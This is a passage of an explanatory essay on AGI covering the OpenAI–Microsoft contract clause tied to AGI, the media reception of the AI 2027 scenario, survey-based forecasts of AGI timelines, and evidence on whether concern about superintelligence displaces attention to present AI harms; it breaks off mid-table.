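The failed promise may not have been the only cause. The historian Jon Agar showed in 2020 that the council had steered the supposedly independent report from the start, and that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research was closely tied to practical problems. He might have disliked a science of general intelligence even if its researchers had promised less. Rivalry with Japan revived the field in 1983, when the government responded to a Japanese plan for a new generation of computers by launching the Alvey programme. Public money returned on a large scale, although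 human-level machines were still far off.

If investors lost faith in superintelligence now, Safe Superintelligence would have a large reserve of cash and be in much the same position as the British laboratories. Anthropic would still have customers, and it had about $130 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. But it has promised to buy $111 billion of computing from Google, $110 billion from Amazon and $31 billion from Microsoft, even if it doesn't use it all. All three own shares in Anthropic, so if its growth stalled so badly that it could not pay, they would lose both a customer and an investment.

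## When the arrival of AGI is a term in a contract

From 2019 to 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft had a contract in which valuable rights depended on whether OpenAI had achieved AGI. Both sides of a contract can easily measure how much computing power a customer has used, but to apply this term the companies needed a definition of AGI and someone to decide whether OpenAI had met it. They revised the arrangement several times, and in April 2026 they replaced nearly all of it with dates and a sum of money.

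### A licence for everything short of AGI

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019, with $1 billion. OpenAI needed money for computers but did not want to become a product company. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, recounts from the companies' own statements that OpenAI planned instead to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. The licence would exclude AGI. This suited a non-profit whose mission was that AGI should benefit everyone, since OpenAI could sell its early work to pay for its later work. Microsoft probably saw the exclusion as a small concession at a time when OpenAI's best language model, GPT-2, could barely produce a page of coherent text.

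The contract became public only in 2026, as an exhibit in a lawsuit. The 36-page document defines AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's Charter, according to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*, a notice on the news site The Verge. But when OpenAI announced the deal, it described AGI in grander terms, as a system that masters more fields than any one person and matches the world's experts in each.

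Neither description included a test for whether AGI had arrived. The licence left that decision to OpenAI's board, according to a complaint by Elon Musk's lawyers reproduced in HackerNoon's *OpenAI sued by Elon Musk for violating non-profit charter*. Accounts differ on how much Microsoft would have lost if the board had decided that it had. Willison describes the clause as cancelling Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology, while a Wall Street Journal report, summarised in Slashdot's *What is AGI?*, describes a power to limit access to future technology. The Journal's version fits the phrase "pre-AGI technologies" better. In either case, OpenAI stood to gain from its own board's decision that AGI had arrived.

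### The $100 billion test

In December 2024 The Information reported, based on documents OpenAI had given to investors, that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a financial test for AGI in 2023. Under this test, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion.

The amount follows from the cap that OpenAI then placed on investors' returns. According to the technology news site GeekWire, Musk's lawyer showed Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board when Nadella testified in May 2026. The memo projected a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion, so Microsoft would apparently have received most of the $100 billion. The test sensibly protects an investor, because Microsoft would keep its rights until OpenAI could pay what it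 owed. OpenAI would then be free to use AGI for everyone's benefit.

As a definition of AGI, though, the profit threshold measures something different from the Charter's comparison between machines and human workers. Suppose five companies each had a system that outperformed people at most paid work. All five would have AGI by the Charter's definition, but competition might push prices so low that none of them made $100 billion. A company can also earn that much without AGI, as Alphabet did in 2024, when it made about $100 billion in net profit, mostly from advertising.

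Profits also add up over time. Fletcher and Khan point out that if a product's ordinary accounts decide the matter, the test merely gives Microsoft a period in which to benefit, perhaps ten years on their estimate. A product that made $10 billion a year would become AGI at the end of its tenth year without having improved at all. (The reported wording asks whether systems are able to generate the profit, so someone might have had to judge a forecast instead.)

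The memo to Microsoft's board also had a footnote about a 20 per cent annual increase from 2025, which could roughly double Microsoft's return within four years. If the threshold for AGI was the total OpenAI owed its early investors, and that total grew at the same rate, the threshold would have risen every year regardless of progress in AI, from $100 billion to about $207 billion after four years.

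### An expert panel, and then fixed dates

By mid-2025 the definition of AGI had become part of a bitter renegotiation. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's executives believed they were close to declaring AGI. On a podcast in February, Nadella had called self-declared AGI milestones "nonsensical benchmark hacking". The Decoder noted that in March OpenAI had stopped describing AGI as a sudden event and now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. This weakened the company's case for a single date, although its contract still required it to choose one.

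Under a new agreement the companies announced on 28 October 2025, OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft did not say who would choose the experts or what test they would apply. In February 2026 the companies said the contract's definition of AGI had not changed, but again did not disclose it. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether the panel would have to compare machines with workers, estimate profits or do both.

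The October 2025 agreement also dropped most of OpenAI's 2019 exclusion of AGI from Microsoft's licence. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would now run until 2032 and include models built after AGI, with safety conditions. Several other rights still depended on the panel until Microsoft announced a further amendment on 27 April 2026.

| Right or payment | October 2025 | April 2026 |
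|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Until 2032, but exclusive only until AGI | Until 2032, not exclusive |
| Microsoft's exclusive right to host OpenAI's programming interface, through which developers use its models | Until AGI | Ended; OpenAI may use any cloud provider |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft of a share of revenue | Until the panel verifies AGI | Until 2030 whatever OpenAI's technology achieves, up to a fixed total |
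| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or until 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |

None of the rights and payments that the companies described in April 2026 still depends on AGI. Willison and The Verge both conclude that the clause is dead. They are very probably right about the money and the main licence, but the rights to research methods are less certain, because the April announcement mentions neither them nor the panel. If the October terms for those rights still apply, a verified declaration of AGI could end the rights early, but only by a few years, since they expire in 2030 anyway.

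### What a declaration was worth

Under the October 2025 terms, OpenAI would gain from an early declaration of AGI and Microsoft from a late one. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, a news report on the April amendment, puts the revenue share at 20 per cent. Suppose, using invented numbers, that OpenAI's revenue over four years is $50 billion, $75 billion, $100 billion and $125 billion. If the panel verifies AGI at the end of the first year, OpenAI owes Microsoft $10 billion. If the panel never does, OpenAI owes $70 billion by the end of the fourth year, and more after that. The April amendment limits the total to $38 billion, according to a report by The Information cited by GeekWire. If that limit applied to these four years alone, OpenAI would owe at most $38 billion for them.

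| Terms | AGI verified after one year | AGI not verified |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $10 billion | $70 billion |
| April 2026, with the reported limit | $38 billion | $38 billion |

So the panel's decision could have been worth $60 billion to OpenAI over three years. Microsoft would have lost less, roughly $44 billion, because it owned about 27 per cent of OpenAI and would have shared in whatever OpenAI kept. Under the April terms, the declaration has no effect on what either company receives.

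Each company also had reasons to want the opposite. OpenAI depended on Microsoft's computers and needed its support for the 2025 restructuring, so declaring AGI might have done it more harm than good. OpenAI probably gained more from being able to threaten a declaration in negotiations. Microsoft had to stay within limits on computing power if it used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI, but only until OpenAI declared AGI.

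Fletcher and Khan observe that a contractual threshold can reward delay, vagueness about what a system can do, and gradual changes to the definition, even when the technology stays the same. The sums above show how strong that incentive could have been, but not that either company acted on it. OpenAI announced no declaration in the six months between the two agreements.

### AGI in Musk's lawsuit

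Musk, who had helped found OpenAI and given it about $38 million, tried to use the exclusion of AGI against the company. In the *Musk v. Altman complaint* (2024), filed in a San Francisco court on 29 February, he argued that GPT-4 was already AGI and that Microsoft therefore had no right to it. He suggested that Q*, an unreleased OpenAI project, might be an even clearer example. He complained that Microsoft still had access to everything because OpenAI's board had not found that AGI had arrived.

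He later withdrew that suit and brought another in federal court. Fletcher and Khan report that, according to a 2024 filing in the dispute, three models, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, had achieved a form of AGI. By the profit test, those models probably fell far short of AGI, since OpenAI expected a loss that year. In its answer to the federal suit, OpenAI (2025) described AGI as artificial intelligence "with the ability to outperform humans", which, taken literally, would include a chess program.

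By the time the case reached a jury in Oakland, the main question was whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed a charity. The trial began on 27 April 2026, the same day that Microsoft and OpenAI announced their amendment, though there is no evidence of a connection. AGI came up mostly as something people had wanted to control. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* lists a September 2017 email in which two other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, warned Musk that his proposed structure could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Quartz (2026) reported that Musk asked in court whether people really wanted Microsoft to control "digital superintelligence". Redmondmag's *Nadella testimony sharpens focus on Microsoft role* (2026) reported that the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, warned the lawyers not to turn the case into a broad trial about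 the dangers of AI.

On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) explains that because Musk had missed a three-year deadline, the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its non-profit structure. Musk said he would appeal. The court never decided whether any model was AGI, and it probably would not have needed to in order to resolve the remaining claims, such as breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment.

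### Who may declare AGI

The contract first gave OpenAI's board the power to declare that AGI had arrived, and later gave it to OpenAI and the panel together. Their decision would have determined what Microsoft could use and what OpenAI had to pay. Google, regulators and scientists would not have had to agree, and the same model could have counted as AGI under one contract but not another. The experts on the panel would have been more independent than the board, but they would still have applied a definition written by the two companies.

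Although nobody triggered the clause, it complicated the negotiations of 2025, and in the agreement that followed Microsoft secured rights to models built after AGI. Some of this conflict would have happened anyway, because an exclusive licence has to end at some point and any two companies with this much money at stake would have argued about when. Tying the end to AGI added a dispute over whether AGI had arrived, which one side could assert and the other could deny. The companies may have dropped the clause because AGI was too vague a term to decide who received such large sums, or because both thought AGI was close enough to make the risk urgent. Their public statements are compatible with either motive.

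One contract also can't show how common such clauses are. In February 2026 Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) relayed a report that Amazon might invest $15 billion in OpenAI at once and another $35 billion if OpenAI reached an AGI milestone or pursued a stock market listing. The filings confirm that a listing can oblige Amazon to invest the rest. According to GeekWire's *How Amazon's $50B OpenAI deal actually works*, they also mention a separate milestone, but its definition is blacked out. Mentat's *The $35 billion on five days' notice*, an unsigned digest, says that Altman denied the reported AGI trigger. The hidden milestone could be AGI under some definition, or a sales target. Most of the people whom talk of AGI may influence, such as researchers choosing a problem or voters judging a policy, have no contract that defines the term.

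## What the public and experts expect, and what the words change

Most voters and students come across AGI as a predicted date in a news story. The date is usually one figure from a forecaster's range of probabilities, and headlines tend to omit the rest.

### How *AI 2027* reached the public

The best-documented example is Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues' *AI 2027* (2025), which tells Good's sequence as a story with dates. Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, Eli Lifland has an outstanding record in forecasting contests, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it fun to read. A fictional company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research. By January 2027 its newest agent has tripled the pace at which the company improves its algorithms, and over that year AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing everyone at everything. In one of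 the story's two endings, the United States and China keep racing and AI kills nearly everyone in 2030, while in the other, people slow down in time.

*AI 2027* called prediction an "impossible task" and said the events of 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower. Alexander's launch post, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team chose a detailed story to give people something specific to argue with, accepting that it was less likely to come true. A story with ten independent details, each 80 per cent likely, has only an 11 per cent chance of being right throughout.

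The year in the title caused the most confusion. It was the authors' mode, the most likely year for AGI, and their medians were later. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10 per cent chance of arriving in 2026, 20 per cent in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028, 12 per cent in 2029, and 43 per cent later or never. Her mode is 2027, although she thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that AGI will not arrive that year. Her median, the date by which she thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived, falls in 2029. A journalist who compares last year's mode with this year's median will report a delay even if the forecaster has not changed her mind.

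Some early coverage included the forecast's conditions. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) reported that AI would become a superhuman coder in early 2027 "if current trends hold". But in January 2026, after the group had published a new forecasting model, the business magazine Inc. opened *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026) by saying Kokotajlo had predicted that the world would end in April 2027. The scenario has no such event that month, and humanity survives in one of its endings. The Guardian's story, which the Irish Examiner reprinted as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, was more careful but still said that he had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom".

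*Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, published by Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, lists errors in newspaper coverage of the forecasts. Several newspapers compared the old mode with a new figure of a different kind. Some also assumed that the default forecast on the project's website was Kokotajlo's, when it used Lifland's estimates. The forecasters accepted part of the blame because they had not displayed their old medians prominently.

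Kokotajlo had become less confident of an early date for AGI, moving his median by about two and a half years, from 2028 to December 2030. Inc. reported that he now expected superintelligence in 2034, seven years after the date it had attributed to him. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), three months later he moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028 because AI agents were getting better at programming faster than he had expected. An automated coder is an AI so good that a company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using it.

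Vice President JD Vance read the scenario, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), and Yoshua Bengio recommended it. Its critics included the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, and eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) also reports the worry that such stories make people fatalistic. Kokotajlo's group does not seem to want fatalism, since in July 2026 it proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. If governments took up the proposal, *AI 2027* might help to prevent the future it describes, as Gubrud had hoped his own forecast would.

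Warnings from insiders can also leave out probabilities. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had helped to train models at OpenAI and Anthropic, said that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Fortune (2026) called this the first AI warning to become truly mainstream. Anthropic's head of alignment agreed with Coxon, but put the chance at more than 10 per cent within the next decade. That is a longer period than Coxon's, and the estimate allows for an almost 90 per cent chance that it will not happen.

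### How the authors graded themselves

In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and his colleagues estimated that AI was progressing at about 65 per cent of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. At that rate, the progress the scenario predicted for the 21 months between its publication and January 2027 would take 32 months, and its year of runaway progress would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70 and 90 per cent.

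| What the scenario predicted | What happened |
|---|---|
| 85 per cent by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software | 74.5 per cent |
| A company valued at $500 billion by June 2025 | OpenAI reached this in October 2025 |
| OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its rivals in late 2025 | A lead of two months at most among American companies, by the authors' estimate |
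| China starts merging its AI companies' research in mid-2026 | No sign of it by August 2026 |
| Annual revenue of $55 billion and a valuation of $2.5 trillion for the leading company by 2026 | Anthropic had a run rate of about $81 billion in October and a valuation of about $1.8 trillion in November |

The SWE-bench result may be a smaller miss than it looks. In February 2026, an OpenAI audit found that at least 16 per cent of the benchmark's problems had faulty tests that reject some correct solutions. A score of 85 per cent may therefore have been close to the highest a system could legitimately reach.

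The overall grade is only a rough guide, because the authors marked their own work and their different averaging methods gave results from 58 to 84 per cent for 2025. In August they dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one for SWE-bench, so some of the apparent improvement may come from that change. They said their biggest error was overestimating public attention to AI. Survey respondents considered AI less important than the scenario predicted, although the authors suspect that they picked a poor measure.

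### Why experts' dates are decades apart

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, ran the largest recent survey of AI researchers in autumn 2023, with 2,778 participants. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Katja Grace and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the policy research organisation RAND, still described the 2023 survey as the latest large one in early 2026.

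The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026 and published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Superforecasters are people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. The Metaculus figures are from July 2026, when about 1,800 people had answered the first question and 1,900 the second.

| Forecast | What has to exist | Median date |
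|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, tasks | Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, occupations | Machines that can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |
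| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | 2047, on the same condition |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system that passes a Turing test, a language test and a school maths exam, and masters an old video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "general AI" | One system that passes a harder Turing test, answers questions in many subjects, writes programs and can assemble a model car | October 2032 |

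The two AI Impacts dates are the most puzzling. Each researcher was randomly assigned a question about either tasks or occupations. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, yet the median dates are 69 years apart. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap to full automation requiring deployment as well as capability, but both groups were told to consider feasibility, not adoption. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from the wording, perhaps because researchers think of difficulties when asked about a whole job that they don't think of when asked about a list of tasks.

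Even specialists can lose track of which definition belongs to which date. In one place, Sarma and colleagues define the capability expected by 2047 as outperforming humans at every task. Elsewhere they use Müller and Bostrom's much easier condition, which is doing most professions as well as a typical human. (Language models drafted most of the review's text, as the authors disclose.)

The Forecasting Research Institute's median date of 2050 assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave that an 80 per cent chance, so someone who held both views would give AGI only a 40 per cent chance by 2050. Metaculus questions, by contrast, need criteria that somebody can check, and such tests are often easier to meet than the broad ability they stand for.

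Forecasters can also give different dates because they are forecasting different events. As Sarma and colleagues point out, a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

### What the public expects and wants

The American public is much less hopeful about AI than experts are. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts in the United States between August and October. It found that 56 per cent of the experts and 17 per cent of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years, while 39 per cent of the experts and 64 per cent of the public expected it to lead to fewer jobs. The questions were about AI in general, so the gap could reflect different feelings about chatbots as easily as different expectations of AGI.

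Polls have found majorities against building machines smarter than people. In a 2023 survey by the Sentience Institute, a research group that studies attitudes to AI and animals, 63 per cent of Americans supported a ban on smarter-than-human AI. YouGov polled 2,344 British adults in January 2025 for ControlAI, a campaign group, and 60 per cent favoured outlawing such AI. In a Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 American adults that autumn, 64 per cent wanted nobody to develop superhuman AI, either ever or until it is proven safe and controllable, and only 5 per cent supported fast, unregulated development.

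The 64 per cent includes two different groups, since people who want proof of safety first might welcome superintelligence once they had it. ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute campaign for limits on superintelligence, but that does not make their samples wrong. A more serious weakness is that respondents can support a ban in a poll without giving anything up. They might answer differently if they had to weigh a ban against new medicines or the chance that another country would ignore it.

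### What a label changes

Researchers who survey experts have long worried that the terms they use could affect the answers. Müller and Bostrom kept "artificial general intelligence" and "singularity" out of their questionnaire because they thought respondents would associate such terms with particular groups or opinions. They used a new term, "high-level machine intelligence", instead.

Markus Langer and colleagues tested the effect of more ordinary labels in *"Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!"* (2022). In one study, 397 people rated what terms such as "algorithm", "computer program" and "artificial intelligence" suggested to them. In another, 622 people evaluated decision-making systems with the same description but different names. The choice of term changed how complex a system seemed and how much people trusted it.

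In experiments with 4,976 Americans and Britons, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024) found that labelling a news headline as AI-generated made it seem less accurate, whether or not it was true. The effect was only about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false, and it arose mainly because people assumed that AI had written the whole headline without supervision.

The way an AI system is described can change how people judge it. Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) had 310 people talk to a chatbot about mental health and varied only the introduction, which said that the chatbot had caring motives, manipulative motives or no motives. People who believed that it cared found it more trustworthy and thought it worked better.

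None of these experiments used the words "AGI" or "superintelligence", and there are reasons to expect effects in either direction. Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’* argues that "superintelligence" implies a system that knows better than its user, who may then check its answers less carefully. The article offers no data. The polls suggest that the same word could also frighten people and increase support for regulation. Both effects could occur together, since people can rely on a product every day and still want the government to restrict its maker. (Experiments on warnings of human extinction, a separate matter, vary the threat and not the name.)

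### Study, work and savings

There is better evidence that expectations about AI affect people's plans, though it concerns particular jobs and not AGI. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would surpass them within five years, or perhaps ten. Bo Gong and colleagues (2019) surveyed 322 Canadian medical students. They found that 29 per cent thought AI would replace radiologists in the foreseeable future, but 68 per cent thought it would reduce demand for them. Anxiety about AI kept about one in six of those who would otherwise have made radiology their first choice from considering it. Hospitals went on needing radiologists, so students put off by a mistaken forecast may have given up a good career.

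The students gave their own reasons, which are hard to verify. An experiment in Germany provides stronger evidence of cause. Philipp Lergetporer, Katharina Wedel and Katharina Werner (2023) told randomly chosen workers how automatable their occupations were. The information made them more worried about their future at work and, among those in highly automatable occupations, increased willingness to take further training by five percentage points. The study measured what workers said they would do, and some presumably never signed up for a course.

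For AGI itself, the most striking examples are anecdotes. Forbes reported in 2025 that Alice Blair had left MIT because she feared that AGI would kill her before she graduated. The Atlantic reported that Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was not saving for retirement because he did not expect the world to be around. Kokotajlo wrote in February 2024 that he expected to need his money within about three years, and he gave AGI even odds of arriving in that time. All three acted on their beliefs, but they have worked on AI safety and know far more about AGI than most students or savers. We cannot infer from their decisions how many other people have changed their plans.

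### Do missed dates count against the belief?

Will Douglas Heaven of MIT Technology Review argues in *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time* (2025) that belief in AGI resembles a conspiracy theory. In his view, believers think they have seen a truth that others miss, and when a predicted date passes, they choose a new one instead of giving up the idea.

*2025 in AI predictions* rates Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 as mostly false. Musk went on to predict much the same for later years. Another forecaster gave a 60 per cent chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, mathematical problems with a million-dollar reward, in 2025, but none did.

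But moving a date can be the right response to evidence. The hypothetical forecaster with a mode of 2027 gave an 80 per cent chance that AGI would not arrive that year, so a 2027 without AGI would hardly refute her forecast. She should then move her estimate somewhat later, as Kokotajlo did during 2025. A conspiracy theorist, by contrast, treats contrary evidence as irrelevant or as proof of a cover-up.

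Published forecasts of AGI have moved both earlier and later, rather than steadily receding. Müller and Bostrom report that at a 2006 conference on the fiftieth anniversary of AI research, 82 per cent of respondents thought machines would take more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, or would never do so. Lifland's median forecast for AGI was 2060 in 2021, 2031 in April 2025 and 2035 in January 2026. The podcaster Rob Wiblin (2026) describes how OpenAI's first reasoning models made short timelines popular in early 2025, before opinion swung back later that year. These swings may partly reflect mood.

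Models also made measurable progress. METR estimates the length of software task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measuring length by how long the task takes a skilled person. This was 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year later. METR later revised its method, which lowered some recent estimates by up to a fifth, and it considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Still, an increase this large is a reason to expect further progress, independent of any talk of AGI.

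Forecasters have both underestimated and overestimated AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters gave it a 2.3 per cent chance and AI experts 8.6 per cent, on average. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. In another survey, forecasters expected the best SWE-bench score at the end of 2025 to be 88 per cent, but it was 81. They also underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores, which could be proved wrong within months.

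Heaven is right about the part of the belief that AGI and superintelligence "will eventually be built", as the AI Futures Project holds, because no missed date can refute it. Forecasts that matter for decisions now are easier to test, provided that people agree on the milestone. After METR's report on Anthropic in November 2026, many forecasters brought their dates forward. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi thinks that fully automated AI research could well arrive in 2027, but gives it less than even odds and warns that forecasters often use "timelines" for different milestones.

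Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, an unusually early date. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* makes the prediction specific enough to check and puts its probability at about 6 per cent.

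## Does attention to superintelligence displace other concerns?

Some critics object to forecasts of superintelligence whether or not they come true, because they think the forecasts draw attention away from harms that AI already causes. The journal Nature made this case in a June 2023 editorial, shortly after many researchers and executives signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI. The argument is that attention, money and legislative time are limited, so concern about superintelligence leaves less of them for addressing discrimination, surveillance, labour conditions and other present harms.

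"Less" has to mean less than there would otherwise have been. Suppose a parliamentary committee spends 40 hours a year on AI, all of them on present harms. Warnings about superintelligence then persuade it to spend 100 hours on AI, 50 of them on present harms. The share of time for present harms has halved, but they get ten more hours. They have lost out only if the committee would have given them more than 50 hours without the warnings. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, likewise reply that attention is not always zero-sum, because worry about one risk can make people look harder at others. (Uuk works at a campaign group, the Future of Life Institute.)

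The claim that attention to superintelligence displaces other concerns can refer to public worry, research or legislation. An experiment can test the claim about the public, but testing the claims about research and law requires a record of what institutions did over several years.

### Public concern

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments conducted in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 3,000 Americans and Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content but not in tone.

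Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table gives the effect of the existential headlines.

| What people rated | Earlier experiment | June experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks, out of 5 | Up 0.28 | Up 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms, out of 5 | Up 0.18 | Up 0.12, not significant after correction for the number of tests |
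| Impact of immediate harms, out of 10 | Down 0.42, just short of significance after correction | Up 0.11, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harms, out of 10 | Up 0.36, not significant after correction | Up 0.07, not significant |

The only sign of distraction was the fall of 0.42 in May, which did not recur in the larger June experiment. Based on the June figures, the headlines are unlikely to have lowered the rating by more than about 0.2 points out of ten. People in every group also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

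This is good evidence against the simplest claim, that members of the public who read about extinction stop caring about bias. But participants read five headlines once, while real coverage goes on for months. They could also rate every risk highly, whereas a committee with limited time has to choose which to discuss. Hoes put the finding more cautiously than the paper's title does, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the result does not show what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

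Warnings of extinction may not hold the public's attention long enough to displace many other concerns. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such warnings have failed to produce sustained mobilisation, and that people become more concerned about AI when they hear about nearer harms, such as lost jobs or damage to mental health. If so, campaigners against superintelligence have a practical reason to talk about present harms as well.

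### Research

Researchers who study the dangers of AI fall roughly into two communities. AI safety researchers mostly ask how to keep capable systems under control, and AI ethics researchers mostly study unfairness, privacy and accountability in systems already in use. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) mapped who had written with whom across 6,442 papers on safety or ethics, selected from 102,329 published at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. In 83 per cent of collaborations, both authors belonged to the same community.

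The divide is real but less complete than one might think from that number. Just over half of the authors with at least two papers used both safety and ethics terms in their work. Roytburg and Miller also stress that a few people connect the two communities, since the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest chains of co-authors between the two. But when they shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, the figure was still 53 per cent, so most of this concentration comes from the general shape of the network.

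Even if AI safety and AI ethics researchers rarely write papers together, this does not prove that safety work displaces ethics work. If the two fields had entirely separate staff, journals and donors, one could grow without taking resources from the other. Displacement requires competition for the same jobs, grants or conference places, which cannot be established from co-authorship alone.

Changes over time are more informative. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used a language model to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences.

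| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | 6,946 | 20,160 |
| Safety papers | 34 | 1,282 |
| Ethics papers | 318 | 1,213 |
| Ethics papers focused on race | 17 | 69 |

Although safety overtook ethics, the number of ethics papers nearly quadrupled while the total nearly tripled. Research on race grew about as fast as the rest of ethics. The best evidence for displacement in these data comes from the conferences on machine learning and language processing, where ethics fell to 4.2 per cent of papers in 2025 while safety reached 6.4 per cent. Ethics might have grown faster without competition from safety, though nobody can observe that directly.

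It is also doubtful that concern about superintelligence produced most of this growth. Nearly three-quarters of the safety papers were about interpretability, alignment training or red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults), all of which are useful for today's chatbots. Only 28 of the 2,182 papers were mainly about controlling AI systems, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risks.

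Silva and Oduro have a stronger case about what researchers and companies count as safety. Only 11 per cent of safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 per cent of ethics papers. Eight safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. Part of this gap comes from the classification, which put most work on social bias under ethics. But they also checked the wording of the abstracts separately and found that only 3 of the 254 papers about race described racial harm as a safety problem. If companies and governments act only on risks labelled "safety", they could neglect discrimination even if research on it keeps growing.

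Funding figures are much rougher. *AI safety philanthropic capital*, a forecasting model posted on a forum, implies that AI safety received about $217 million in 2025. *AI Ethics Grants* (Almeida, 2026), a post on a grant-search company's blog, reports $500 million from ten foundations for work on AI ethics and governance. The foundations announced this as a five-year programme, so it would be about $100 million a year if spread evenly. In Europe, 18 funders have pledged €10 million for public-interest work, according to the European AI & Society Fund's *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI*. None of these sums includes all spending by companies, governments and universities.

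Even an exact ratio would not show displacement, because displacement depends on what donors would otherwise have done. A philanthropist who funds alignment research for fear of extinction might have given the money to pandemic prevention, not to research on biased hiring software. Existing donors to ethics groups did not obviously lose interest either. In 2021, the Ford Foundation granted the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after that spring's warnings that AI could cause extinction, it granted the group $1.33 million over three years.

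### Law

Silva and Oduro cite new laws on frontier models in California and New York as signs that political aims have shifted from harms to the public towards catastrophic risks. But both states also passed laws on present harms in 2025.

| Legislature | Present harms | Frontier or general-purpose models |
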